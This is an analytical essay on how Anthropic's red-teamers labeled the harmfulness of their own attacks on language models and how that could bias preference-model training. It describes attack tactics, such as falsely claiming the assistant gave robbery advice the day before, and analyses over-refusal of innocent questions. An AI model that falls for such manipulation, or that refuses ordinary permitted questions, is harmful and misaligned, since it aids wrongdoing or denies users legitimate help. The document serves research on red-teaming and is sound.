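# Red-teamers labeling the harmfulness of their own adversarial conversations

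## Who judged the harm in Anthropic's red-teaming data, and how?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. With a language model, the attack is usually a conversation in which a person tries to draw out replies the developer would not want, such as bomb-making instructions or hate speech. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, described two uses for the results in a September 2022 policy memo, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Developers learn where a model is weak, and they can use the recorded attacks in training to make the next model more resistant.

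In the red-teaming data that Anthropic collected in 2021 and 2022, the paid workers who wrote the attacks also supplied the harm labels needed for training. At every turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they graded the whole attack. Under this arrangement, called self-labeling here, a conversation could go into the training data without anyone else having read it.

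Two papers from 2022 describe the work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April) explains how Anthropic turned workers' choices into a trained assistant. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues) focuses on the attacks and the people who made them. Anthropic put up the paper's web page on August 22, and the memo of the same title followed in September. Other developers have relied heavily on the data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the published comparisons and counted over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on them.

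### From a choice between two replies to a trained assistant

A preference model is a language model whose job is to predict people's choices. Each item of its training data contains a conversation so far, two candidate replies, and a mark for the reply that a person preferred. After training, the preference model gives any reply a single number. Only differences between numbers carry meaning. If reply A scores r(A) and reply B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person would prefer A is

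P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

Attackers marked the more harmful of two replies, and Ganguli and colleagues trained a preference model to favor the other one. They call the model's output a harmlessness score, and a lower score means a more harmful reply. They also trained the preference model on separate comparisons of helpfulness, since a language model can become harmless simply by refusing to help with anything.

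Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the preference model instead of the workers to judge replies. The assistant replies to a prompt, the preference model scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Bai and colleagues ran this step on 137,000 prompts from their collected conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written, so a pattern in the workers' choices could shape the assistant's behavior on far more material than any worker had seen.

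### One conversation, from plan to rating

Ganguli and colleagues told attackers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things." They offered a short list of sample topics, encouraged creativity, and asked attackers to stick to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity. They also warned attackers that the content could be upsetting and told them to stay within their own tolerance.

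The attacker writes a short plan before sending the first message. Suppose the plan is to get tips on robbing a bank by pretending that the assistant gave some the day before, a trick that Bai and colleagues suggested to their regular workers. The attacker thanks the assistant for yesterday's advice, asks for more, and receives two replies. One denies having given any advice and declines to help, while the other plays along and recommends a quiet hour. The attacker marks the second reply as more harmful.

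That mark is a harm comparison. It records which reply was worse and also steers the conversation, because the worse reply stays in the transcript and the other is dropped. The attacker's next message, perhaps about the alarm, therefore goes to an assistant that has already agreed to help. Two more replies appear, and the attacker chooses again. Because the worse reply is always kept, the conversation tends to become more harmful as it goes on. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns but didn't enforce a number, and most conversations ran from one to four.

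Attackers could also indicate how strongly they felt about a choice. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally. Any remaining choice between two insults therefore counts as much in training as one between a refusal and usable criminal advice.

At the end of each conversation, the attacker rated how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad. This success rating ran from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Each paid task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics. Ganguli and colleagues assigned the models at random and did not tell attackers which one they were talking to.

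### What each judgment was for

The same red-teamer gives the harm comparisons and the success rating within minutes, so the two are easy to confuse. For a harm comparison, the red-teamer judges which of two replies at one point in the conversation is more harmful, which doesn't show whether both were harmless or both were very harmful. The success rating is given once for the whole conversation, so a four-turn attack yields four harm comparisons and one rating. The rating also reflects how well the attacker did.

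Ganguli and colleagues trained the preference model only on the harm comparisons. They used the success ratings to measure how well attacks worked against twelve versions of the assistant, four types in three sizes. The plain type had almost no safety measures. The second type had a prompt of fourteen sample conversations that modeled good behavior. In the third, known as rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote sixteen replies and the attacker saw only the two that the preference model ranked least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. An attacker's odd choices between replies could therefore affect how some versions behaved, while overly generous success ratings could only distort Anthropic's picture of which versions were safe.

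Ganguli and colleagues also scored each attack by running the preference model over the assistant's replies and keeping the lowest harmlessness score. This was hardly an independent check, since the preference model had been trained to recognize harm from attackers' choices. Still, the two measures gave different results on one of the paper's main findings. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger when measured by harmlessness score, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The researchers concede in a footnote that RLHF trains a model to do well on the harmlessness score, so some of the improvement is a direct result of the training method.

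In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) later trained a language model to predict the 0-to-4 success rating from a full conversation. They used its predictions as an additional measure of harmfulness, never as a reward. They describe the assistant giving one reply per turn in the rated conversations, while Ganguli and colleagues describe two, and neither paper explains the difference. If some rated conversations did show only one reply per turn, they could not have produced harm comparisons, and fewer attacks have both a success rating and a harm comparison than the earlier account implies.

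### How much data, and from whom

The base set in the April paper holds 42,000 red-team comparisons, each a choice between replies, while the August paper reports 38,961 attacks, each a whole conversation. Bai and colleagues estimate about four comparisons per conversation, so their 42,000 would come from roughly 10,000 conversations. The base set also contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, from a parallel task in which workers asked for ordinary assistance and picked the better reply. Later rounds added 74,000 more helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 from red teaming, which left the red-team share at a little over a quarter of the total.

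Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 targeted the largest prompted model, which has 52 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues collected so many of these conversations because they used the comparisons from them to train the preference model. The other attacks, more than half of the total, therefore served to measure models rather than to train the preference model.

The two papers overlap in those conversations with the large prompted model. Bai and colleagues gathered their base set with a 52-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce the effect of the same kind of prompt. Ganguli and colleagues treat such models as variants of the prompted type, and refer readers to the April paper for the models that learned from their red-team data. At four comparisons each, 17,739 conversations would give about 71,000 comparisons, well above 42,000. Many conversations stopped short of four turns, Bai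 and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences, and collection ran from November 2021 to June 2022, two months past the April paper, any of which could help explain the gap. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues count 42,496 human-written red-team prompts and credit them to the August paper. Each prompt is a conversation up to one of the attacker's messages, which is also the point at which an attacker makes a harm comparison. The near match with 42,000 suggests that the April and August papers drew on one pool.

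Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States as attackers, 307 from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour, so only the Mechanical Turk workers could raise their hourly pay by working faster.

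About 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 conversations each. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern early in their own collection, which included the helpfulness task, where roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. What the preference model learned about harm probably comes far more from a few dozen people than the figure of 324 workers would suggest.

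Anyone can download the attacks. According to the datasheet in Ganguli and colleagues' appendix, each record contains the transcript, the model's type and size, the attacker's plan, the success rating, an anonymous number for the attacker and the platform the attacker came from. It also contains the lowest harmlessness score in the transcript and a harmlessness score for the plan. Reviewers, who read conversations that others had written, added topic tags to a random sample of 1,000. The datasheet lists no field for the replies that attackers didn't choose or for the reviewers' own success ratings of the sample. The harm comparisons are in a separate collection, which Chehbouni and colleagues audited. An outsider would have to match the two collections by their text before checking whether attackers who graded themselves generously also chose differently between replies.

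### The reasons for the design

Neither paper argues at length that attackers are the right people to judge their own attacks. Most of the stated reasons explain other features of the task.

Red-teamers received two replies to each message. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same message can draw a safe reply once and a harmful one the next time. Ganguli and colleagues reasoned that a second reply doubles the attacker's chances of catching a failure. A pair of replies also provides the data needed to train a preference model. Both advantages would remain if someone else judged the replies. There is also a practical reason for the attacker to choose, though the researchers do not mention it: someone has to pick the reply that the next message will answer, and the attacker is the only person there. But a reviewer could have gone through the stored pairs afterwards and made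 a separate choice for training the model.

Asking for the more harmful reply let attackers push a model as far as it would go. It also avoided a problem Bai and colleagues had seen in early versions, when workers who were trying to provoke harm were sometimes confused by having to pick the least harmful reply, and made errors. The confusion came from attacking and judging at once, so a separate reviewer could have picked the less harmful reply without difficulty. Self-labeling therefore helps explain why Anthropic asked for the more harmful reply, but that preference doesn't explain why Anthropic had red-teamers label their own conversations. Bai and colleagues later advised others to collect the less harmful reply, partly because they suspected that their own choice had encouraged evasive refusals such as "I can't answer that."

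The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept too complex and subjective to define. Bai and colleagues argued more generally that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. A reviewer has intuitions too, so neither argument favors the attacker as judge. The choice of judge matters more without a definition, because the judge's own idea of harm becomes the working one. Attackers' ideas of harm varied widely. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some tried to get the assistant to talk about farts or alphabet soup while others asked about bestiality and violent crime, and nothing in the data marked the difference in severity. Some attackers also had more guidance than others, because partway through the project Bai and colleagues sent their regular workers a list of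 suggestions, including one to treat confident factual errors as harmful.

Red-teaming papers still often leave harm undefined. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own. Judging is now mostly automated. Trained classifiers were used in 39 of the papers, language models in 35 and human annotators in 13, and some papers combined several of these. Wan and colleagues also had eight automated judges assess the same replies from two models. The share of attacks counted as successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending mostly on the judge.

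Bai and colleagues checked the data lightly in the hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as worthwhile for the effort as a smaller set with closer validation. This bears only indirectly on who judged harm, because the attacker's choice stands by default when there is no budget for a second opinion. The appeal to the crowd is also weaker than it sounds. Crowds correct individual mistakes when many people judge the same thing, and here one person judged each pair. Errors could cancel out only later, as the preference model learned patterns across thousands of different pairs. That may well remove the effect of random mistakes, but it will not remove a bias that most attackers share, and it may not remove the influence of the 50 busiest attackers' habits.

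The remaining reason concerns the workers' ability to judge. Bai and colleagues conjectured that workers who wrote well and drew the assistant into interesting discussions would also be better at telling which replies were helpful or harmful. So they spot-checked the writing for sophistication and variety, and did not screen workers on the quality of their choices. This was practical because a researcher can see fairly quickly whether a conversation is inventive, while choosing correctly between two strange replies may take real thought. However, the conjecture is only about competence, in both the helpfulness and red-teaming tasks, and does not address an attacker's interest in how the attack turns out.

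It is also unclear how many attackers went through this vetting. Bai and colleagues kept a select group of around 30 workers, chosen largely for their conversations, and a larger general group that worked less regularly, mainly on red-team tasks. Ganguli and colleagues publish a demographic survey of 115 attackers, and nearly all its figures match those Bai and colleagues give for the general group. This suggests that many of the attackers came from outside the select group, though the survey doesn't show how many of the attacks they wrote.

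The closest test of the conjecture is in an appendix to the April paper. Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, including the choices between replies, and found that agreement between writer and reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Workers who took on difficult topics tended to get low agreement because the choices were harder. The researchers then considered rating workers by how well they reviewed, but these results matched poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks of what the same workers had written. They attributed this to the difficulty of measuring quality in open-ended conversations, which is fair, since all of the measures were noisy. But if good writers were reliably good judges, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

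## What did attackers know about their own intent, and how could it change the labels?

Attackers knew the purpose of each message they wrote, which other readers could only infer. Suppose an attacker plans to get help with a burglary and starts by asking how people can tell that a house is empty. One reply lists the signs, such as uncollected mail and windows that stay dark all evening, and the other declines to discuss it. Someone who reads only the words might take the list for advice to a family about to go on vacation. The attacker knows that a burglar could use the list to pick a target, and marks it as the more harmful reply.

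The best argument for self-labeling is that attackers know their own intent. The harm in a reply often depends on what the person does with it, and people with bad plans don't always reveal them. They can also split a plan into questions that each look harmless. The attacker knows how the questions fit together and can recognize the reply that supplies what the plan was missing.

The attackers presumably weren't planning real burglaries, though. They made up the burglary story to get the assistant to say something bad. They are the best authority on that story, but not on whether a real burglar would find the reply useful. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether attackers who asked for bomb-making or methamphetamine instructions understood enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers. They suggested bringing in specialist organizations, or letting attackers flag the attacks that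 only an expert could evaluate.

### How much do readers miss?

Several studies compare authors' labels with readers' labels for the same text. None involved red teaming, so they apply to attackers only by analogy.

In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it literally, and a linguist removed tweets whose explanations were unclear. Three other people, without access to the users' intent, then labeled each tweet in the test set, and the majority decided the label. The majority label missed 26 of the 87 tweets (30%) that were meant sarcastically. It also marked 111 tweets as sarcastic, 50 of which (45%) were not meant that way.

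Some of this gap may have little to do with intent. The outsiders also disagreed with each other. Each pair had a Cohen's kappa between 0.36 and 0.39, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.51 between the majority's label and the author's. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. But they suggest that sarcasm is hard to label consistently even when the author's intent isn't part of the comparison.

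Readers are worse at judging emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral." Six outsiders then labeled each post. Agreement between the outsiders' labels and the writer's, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Outsiders who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than those who differed on at least two of these, with F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.28 out of 1. F1 penalizes both missed emotions and wrongly added ones. Language models scored 0.40.

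*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) studied customer-service chats, which are closer in form to a red-team conversation. It also reports low agreement between participants' own emotion labels and outsiders' labels. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, averaged 0.21.

An attacker's task differs from all of these in two ways. First, a harm comparison has only two options, so readers should find it easier to match an attacker's answer than a choice among 28 labels. Second, the tweeters and posters labeled their own words, while attackers labeled a model's words and had inside knowledge of only their own half of the conversation.

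Li and colleagues also criticize outside labels only for private states such as emotions and opinions. They consider outside labels appropriate for toxicity and hate speech, where a range of perceptions is useful. Red-team data contains both kinds. Whether a list of signs helps a burglar depends on a plan the reader can't see, but a reader can recognize a slur without knowing why someone wanted it. When reviewers tagged a sample of Ganguli and colleagues' attacks by topic, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common tags. The attacker's private knowledge therefore probably made little difference to the label for much of the data.

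Asking annotators to take a reader's perspective may also produce more consistent labels. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a paper on emotions in news headlines, cites earlier work by Buechel and Hahn in which annotators agreed more when they labeled from that perspective. Consistent labels are easier for a model to learn from, although readers can all make the same mistake.

### Reading the plan into the reply

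Knowing the plan can also lead attackers to mislabel replies. Suppose the assistant answers the question about empty houses by suggesting a timer for the lamps and a friend to collect the mail. This advice helps protect a house and does very little for a burglar, but an attacker who has been thinking about burglary may still read it as a hint about what to look for and mark it as more harmful than a refusal. Similarly, an attacker trying to get a sexist joke may read contempt into a bland remark. When both replies are harmless, even a slight tendency to see harm that isn't there can determine which one the attacker marks as worse. Discarding the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, would remove such a choice only if the attacker felt unsure about it.

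Experimental evidence suggests that people misjudge how well others understand them. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. The University of Chicago's *All research* page gives a typical example, "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle." The speakers consistently overestimated how often the listener had understood them, but overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not. This suggests that knowing the intended meaning is not enough to cause the error, and that being the speaker contributes to it.

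Keysar's explanation, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle, is an illusion of control like that of people who think a lottery ticket has better odds because they picked the numbers. Attackers were at least as involved as the speakers, since they invented the plan and wrote the messages themselves. But the speakers read out sentences that the researchers had supplied, and the Chicago Maroon reports that Keysar and Henly acknowledged the results may not carry over to people who choose their own words.

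*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments showing that people also tend to overestimate how well they can communicate by e-mail, where tone and emotion are hard to convey. The last two experiments suggested that people have difficulty stepping outside their own perspective, since writers "hear" their message in a way that the recipient may not. The University of Chicago page describes a similar problem among doctors in training who hand over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not recognize what the departing intern considered the most important piece of information, yet the interns thought the handoffs had gone well.

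The link is loose because these people were judging whether someone had understood them, while attackers were judging harm. The most likely connection is that an attacker who feels the hidden purpose was obvious will treat a helpful answer as knowing assistance with a crime, though the assistant may only have answered the question a homeowner would ask.

### What a preference model learns without the plan

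Bai and colleagues' preference model scores each reply using only the conversation, without information about the attacker's plan. If a burglar and a vacationer type the same question and get the same reply, the model must give both replies the same score.

When identical conversations come with conflicting labels, training pushes the model toward their average. Say that a fraction q of the labels mark a reply as the worse one, and the model predicts this with probability p. The average training penalty is −q log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. The average can also be broken down by what people meant:

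P(label | dialogue) = sum over intents of P(intent | dialogue) × P(label | dialogue, intent)

The first term in the product is how often people who write these words have a given intent. It depends on whose conversations are in the training data, and in red-team data almost everyone means harm. The second term is how often a judge who knows the intent would apply the label. Attackers' knowledge of their own plans affects only this second term.

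In a hypothetical example, judges compare a helpful answer about empty houses with a refusal. They mark the answer as worse 80% of the time when they know the person asking has bad intent, and 10% of the time when they know the intent is innocent. A preference model trained only on red-team data learns the 80% rate. If only 1% of the public who ask this question mean harm, the right average for the public is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 10%, or about 11%.

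At 80%, the refusal scores about 1.4 points higher than the answer, while at 11%, the answer scores about 2.1 points higher. In this example, RLHF based on red-team data alone would train the assistant to refuse a question that 99 out of 100 people ask innocently. The average label would be wrong for the public even if every attacker's label were correct for the plan behind it. If attackers also read their plans into harmless replies, the 80% rises and the error grows.

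However, the 11% is only a frequency and doesn't account for how bad the rare cases are. Refusing a question that could help someone make a biological weapon might be right even if only one person in a hundred meant harm. The attackers' labels don't correct for this either, because Bai and colleagues gave every comparison they kept the same weight.

Attackers' private knowledge is still useful in training when the wording hints at their intent. For example, an attacker might ask which signs of an empty house "the neighbors wouldn't notice." A preference model trained on many attackers' labels could learn to respond to that phrase even if most readers would overlook it.

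*Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) compared human readers with a model trained on posts from the social network Vent, where writers had labeled their own emotions. On 2,640 labels, the model predicted the writers' emotions slightly better than the readers did (F1 scores of 0.181 and 0.151), and the gap nearly disappeared for broader categories (0.395 and 0.383). So writers' labels can teach a model something that readers miss, but in this case it wasn't much. If an attacker's words give no hint of intent, labels based on that intent can only raise the average penalty for everyone who uses those words.

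Intent should usually become clearer as a conversation goes on. A person who asks about empty houses and then about quiet ways through a back door has narrowed down what they might be planning. If hidden intent caused many of the preference model's errors, its accuracy should improve after the first turn. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn and barely changed after that. This is only weak evidence that hidden intent was not the main source of error. Later choices may be harder for other reasons, and the test conversations probably included ordinary requests for help.

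### How helpfulness data could offset the problem

The helpfulness comparisons shift the average back toward innocent use, because training treats them and the harm comparisons the same way, as pairs of a preferred reply and a rejected one. Suppose that in helpfulness data the answer about empty houses loses to the refusal 10% of the time, as it does under innocent intent in the example. If the question appeared in both kinds of data in the base set's nearly even proportions, the answer would lose 44% of the time and so narrowly beat the refusal. Including the later rounds, which added mostly helpfulness data, would lower that figure to about 29%.

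These calculations depend on how often ordinary users ask the same question, which the overall proportions don't show. Workers who want help with a recipe or a cover letter rarely ask how to spot an empty house. In the example, the refusal wins once red-teamers account for more than about 57% of the conversations with that wording, and they could easily do so while supplying a small share of the whole dataset.

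Bai and colleagues showed that mixing helpfulness and red-team data works in general. They trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of red-team data in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, while those trained on a mixture could handle both. Larger models were less sensitive to the balance. Raising the weight on red-team data tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the model with 52 billion.

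The researchers tentatively suggest that a preference model first classifies a conversation by the kind of data it resembles, then scores the reply accordingly. This would work well if attacks never looked like ordinary requests. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues used a language model's internal activations to measure each prompt's distance from the helpfulness data. At best, the method ranked a random red-team prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful prompts as examples, this rose to about 94%.

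Most attacks were therefore recognizable, and few innocent users write like that, which limits the damage from averaging. The less recognizable attacks probably include many of the disguised ones, where the attacker's private knowledge matters most. It's also unclear whether the method detected bad intent or just unusual topics. If a preference model sorts conversations by topic, it could group a novelist's question about burglary with the attacks and cause a refusal, which researchers measure as over-refusal.

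### What Anthropic did with the written plans

Attackers wrote short plans before starting, which gave Anthropic a record of what they intended. Ganguli and colleagues later estimated how harmful those intentions were by running the preference model on each plan as if it were a reply.

The plans' scores averaged around 1. The lowest-scoring (most harmful) reply in each conversation was typically around 0, with a long tail of much more harmful ones. The researchers concluded that the plans scored as less harmful than the assistant's replies. This comparison is somewhat lopsided because each plan has a single score, while the figure for replies is the worst score in each conversation.

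In a footnote, Ganguli and colleagues call this use of the preference model "out of distribution," meaning that the input was unlike the model's training data. The model had learned to compare two replies from an AI assistant to the same message, but people wrote the plans, and each plan had no message before it and no alternative to compare it with. A plan to "ask about vacation safety" might score as harmless even if the attacker wanted a burglary manual, and a plan full of alarming words might score as harmful whatever the attacker did next.

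Ganguli and colleagues wanted the plans' scores to account for the possibility that some versions of the assistant faced more harmful attacks than others, which would make it unfair to compare how well they resisted attacks. They fitted a statistical model that predicted either the success rating or the lowest harmlessness score of each attack. The predictors were the assistant's type and size, the plan's score, the platform the attacker came from and a separate baseline for each attacker. The main differences between versions of the assistant remained after these adjustments.

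This is reassuring about the comparison between versions, but it doesn't show whether knowing the plan affected the harm comparisons, because the researchers predicted ratings and scores, not choices between replies. The plan's score is also the wrong measure for the averaging problem, because what matters for training is how much of the plan shows in the messages. Two attackers with the same burglary plan get the same plan score, even if one asks for burglary tips outright and the other poses as a worried homeowner.

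The plans are public, so researchers could test this more directly. They could match the plans to the harm comparisons, then train one preference model on the conversations alone and another on the same conversations with the plan added at the top. If the second model predicted the attackers' choices much better, those choices must have depended on something the conversation alone doesn't convey. Researchers could then give the plans to reviewers to find out whether the attackers had seen a real danger or imagined one. Like Keysar and Henly's overhearers, the reviewers would know the intention without having written the messages.

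## Did effort or pride distort the attackers' success ratings?

Attackers rated their own success, and someone who has just spent ten minutes coaxing a model is hardly a neutral judge. After working hard, they could count a small concession as a success. They could also overrate their performance out of pride, and a model that refuses nearly everything could lower their standard for success.

Attackers could also underrate their success. Suppose an attacker wants a full plan for a burglary and gets only two usable tips. The attacker, disappointed not to have the full plan, may rate the conversation a 1. A reader who didn't know what the attacker wanted might find the tips more troubling.

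Ganguli and colleagues tried to measure harm separately from attackers' success. In a footnote, they say they experimented with asking attackers how harmful and how actionable (usable in practice) the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them. For most conversations, the attacker's rating of their own success is therefore the only human score of the whole exchange.

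### How the ratings were distributed

The ratings peaked at 0 and 4, with the larger peak at 0. Attackers reported success about 35% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues don't state which ratings count toward that figure, but when they later reduce the scale to yes or no, they treat 3 and 4 as success.

Attackers often gave themselves a 0 when they could have given a 4 every time to look good, so they probably didn't inflate their ratings across the board. But a smaller bias can't be ruled out, because nobody knows what an unbiased figure would have been.

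Attacks may really tend to either clearly fail or clearly succeed. Attackers may also have treated the five-point scale as a yes-or-no question, which is the quickest way to answer it. If they did, slight inflation could change a borderline rating from "no" to "yes", raising it by four points. If this happened to one attack in ten, the average rating would rise by 0.4.

### Does effort make a result look better?

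Effort justification is the tendency to value something more after working or suffering for it. *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) reports the classic experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 63 college women who were joining a discussion group on the psychology of sex to three conditions, with 21 women in each. In one condition, the women first had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. In another they read five milder words, and in the third they read nothing.

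All the women then heard the same recorded discussion, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. Those who had gone through the severe initiation gave the discussion and its participants a total of 195 points across 17 scales, compared with 171 after the mild initiation and 167 after none. Aronson and Mills attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. Thinking that you suffered for something worthless is uncomfortable, so you decide that it was worth having. An attacker who gets one mildly rude remark after five refusals might likewise overrate the attack's success.

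Attackers were paid, though, which may matter. Kamau, in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and rewarded about half of them just for completing the task. The initiation's effect depended on whether participants got the reward. Dissonance theory would predict a weaker effect for people who can tell themselves they did it for the money.

A large replication also challenges cognitive dissonance theory, on which effort justification is based. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that 39 labs tested nearly 4,900 people, mostly by having students write in favor of higher tuition. The students' attitudes shifted toward what they had written, but they shifted just as much when the students had no choice about writing it. Dissonance theory predicts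 a larger shift when people choose freely. The labs tested the effect of choice rather than effort, so their result is only indirect evidence about effort justification.

A simpler explanation is that people use effort as a sign of quality, which is known as the effort heuristic. Kruger and colleagues proposed it in 2004, after finding that people gave higher ratings to poems, paintings and suits of armor that they thought had taken more work. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. One of the original experiments held up, but another failed at first and gave mixed results in a revised version. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found that whether participants took effort as a sign of quality depended on whether they had just been exposed to the idea that good art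 takes effort or the idea that it takes talent.

In these experiments on the effort heuristic, people judged other people's work. The closest parallel to attackers grading themselves is an experiment by Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille (2014), in *Work More, Then Feel More*. They asked 35 students to write an advertising slogan for an energy drink. They told one group to take their time, come up with as many slogans as possible and then choose one, and the other to settle for the first idea. The high-effort group rated their own slogans 4.84 out of 7 and the low-effort group 3.95, but 24 independent judges rated the two groups' slogans almost the same (2.54 and 2.48).

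If that gap carried over unchanged to the 0-to-4 scale, it would be about 0.6 points. This estimate is very rough because the sample was small and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. The high-effort students had also picked a favorite from several slogans, which could have raised their opinion of it regardless of how hard they had worked.

Studies of how effort affects the value of rewards are less consistent. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* found no consistent evidence that squeezing harder for an item made people value it more, but cautions that the experimenters largely dictated how hard people squeezed. In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, an attempt to vary effort had no significant effect on a brain signal linked to reward. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) write that effort raises the value of an outcome in some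 situations and lowers it in others. An attacker who is tired and annoyed after six refusals may well value a small concession less.

### How well do people judge their own performance?

People's assessments of their own abilities correlate only moderately with their performance. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found a correlation of 0.30 for intelligence among 36,833 people. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* reports 0.32 across a range of tasks. At a correlation of 0.3, self-assessments account for about 9% of the differences in performance.

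These correlations measure whether people who rate themselves higher also perform better, not whether people overrate themselves. A correlation would be perfect even if everyone rated themselves exactly two points too high. So this research is a reason to expect noisy success ratings, but not necessarily inflated ones.

Attackers may also have rated themselves more accurately than the average suggests. Zell and Krizan found that self-assessment is more accurate when it concerns a specific skill and when the task is familiar, simple and objectively scored. Attackers rated one conversation they had just finished, and the most active had finished hundreds. But they had no objective score to match, because Anthropic had not defined "harmful".

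The slogan experiment gives some evidence of overrating. Even students who had settled for their first idea rated it about 1.5 points higher than the judges did. Pride could explain some of that gap. But the judges could compare all 35 slogans, while each student rated only one, so the two groups may have used the scale differently.

Overrating might also depend on skill. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* notes that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most, while the best performers slightly underestimate themselves. If attackers follow this pattern, the weakest would report too many successes and the strongest too few. One explanation for these underestimates is that strong performers assume everyone else does equally well. A skilled attacker might likewise give a reply a low rating because they think anyone could have drawn it out.

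But much of this pattern may be a statistical artifact. *Skill and self-knowledge* reproduced the pattern and found that performance scores, rather than differences in self-insight, overwhelmingly drove it. People who score badly on a test have often had bad luck, so an accurate estimate of their usual ability looks like overconfidence. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* studied a task closer to inventing attacks and reached the conclusion in its title.

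### What happens when harmful replies become rare?

People often widen a category when examples of it become scarce. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, the students began to call dots blue that they had earlier classed as not blue. Neither warning them nor offering them money to stay consistent prevented this. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the students became stricter about what they called blue.

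Another experiment is closer to judging harm. People played members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. An attacker who has seen mostly polite refusals might similarly start to count a slightly tasteless joke as a success.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe earlier experiments in which people widened a category when nobody told them whether their answers were right, and narrowed it when they received feedback. Neither of Anthropic's 2022 papers mentions feedback on success ratings, so the attackers probably worked without it, which favors widening. But Caruso and colleagues note that people without feedback often don't widen the category in visual search tasks, such as spotting road hazards.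 Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), point to studies in which people widened the category when judging women's body size but not men's.

A lower standard would distort comparisons between versions of the assistant only if it affected some versions more than others. Random assignment helps if each conversation could be with a different version, because a run of refusals from one would then make the attacker more generous to whichever came next. Ganguli and colleagues don't say whether the version changed within a set of five conversations.

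The order in which the versions were tested could undo some of that protection. The rejection sampling and RLHF versions relied on a preference model trained on attacks against the prompted version, so Anthropic must have collected many of those attacks first. Attackers who stayed with the project probably saw harmful replies less often as the safer versions arrived, and may have become easier to satisfy, which would make the safer versions look worse than they were. But by the attackers' ratings, rejection sampling was still the hardest version to attack, so any change in standards was too small to hide that difference.

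### What did attackers stand to gain?

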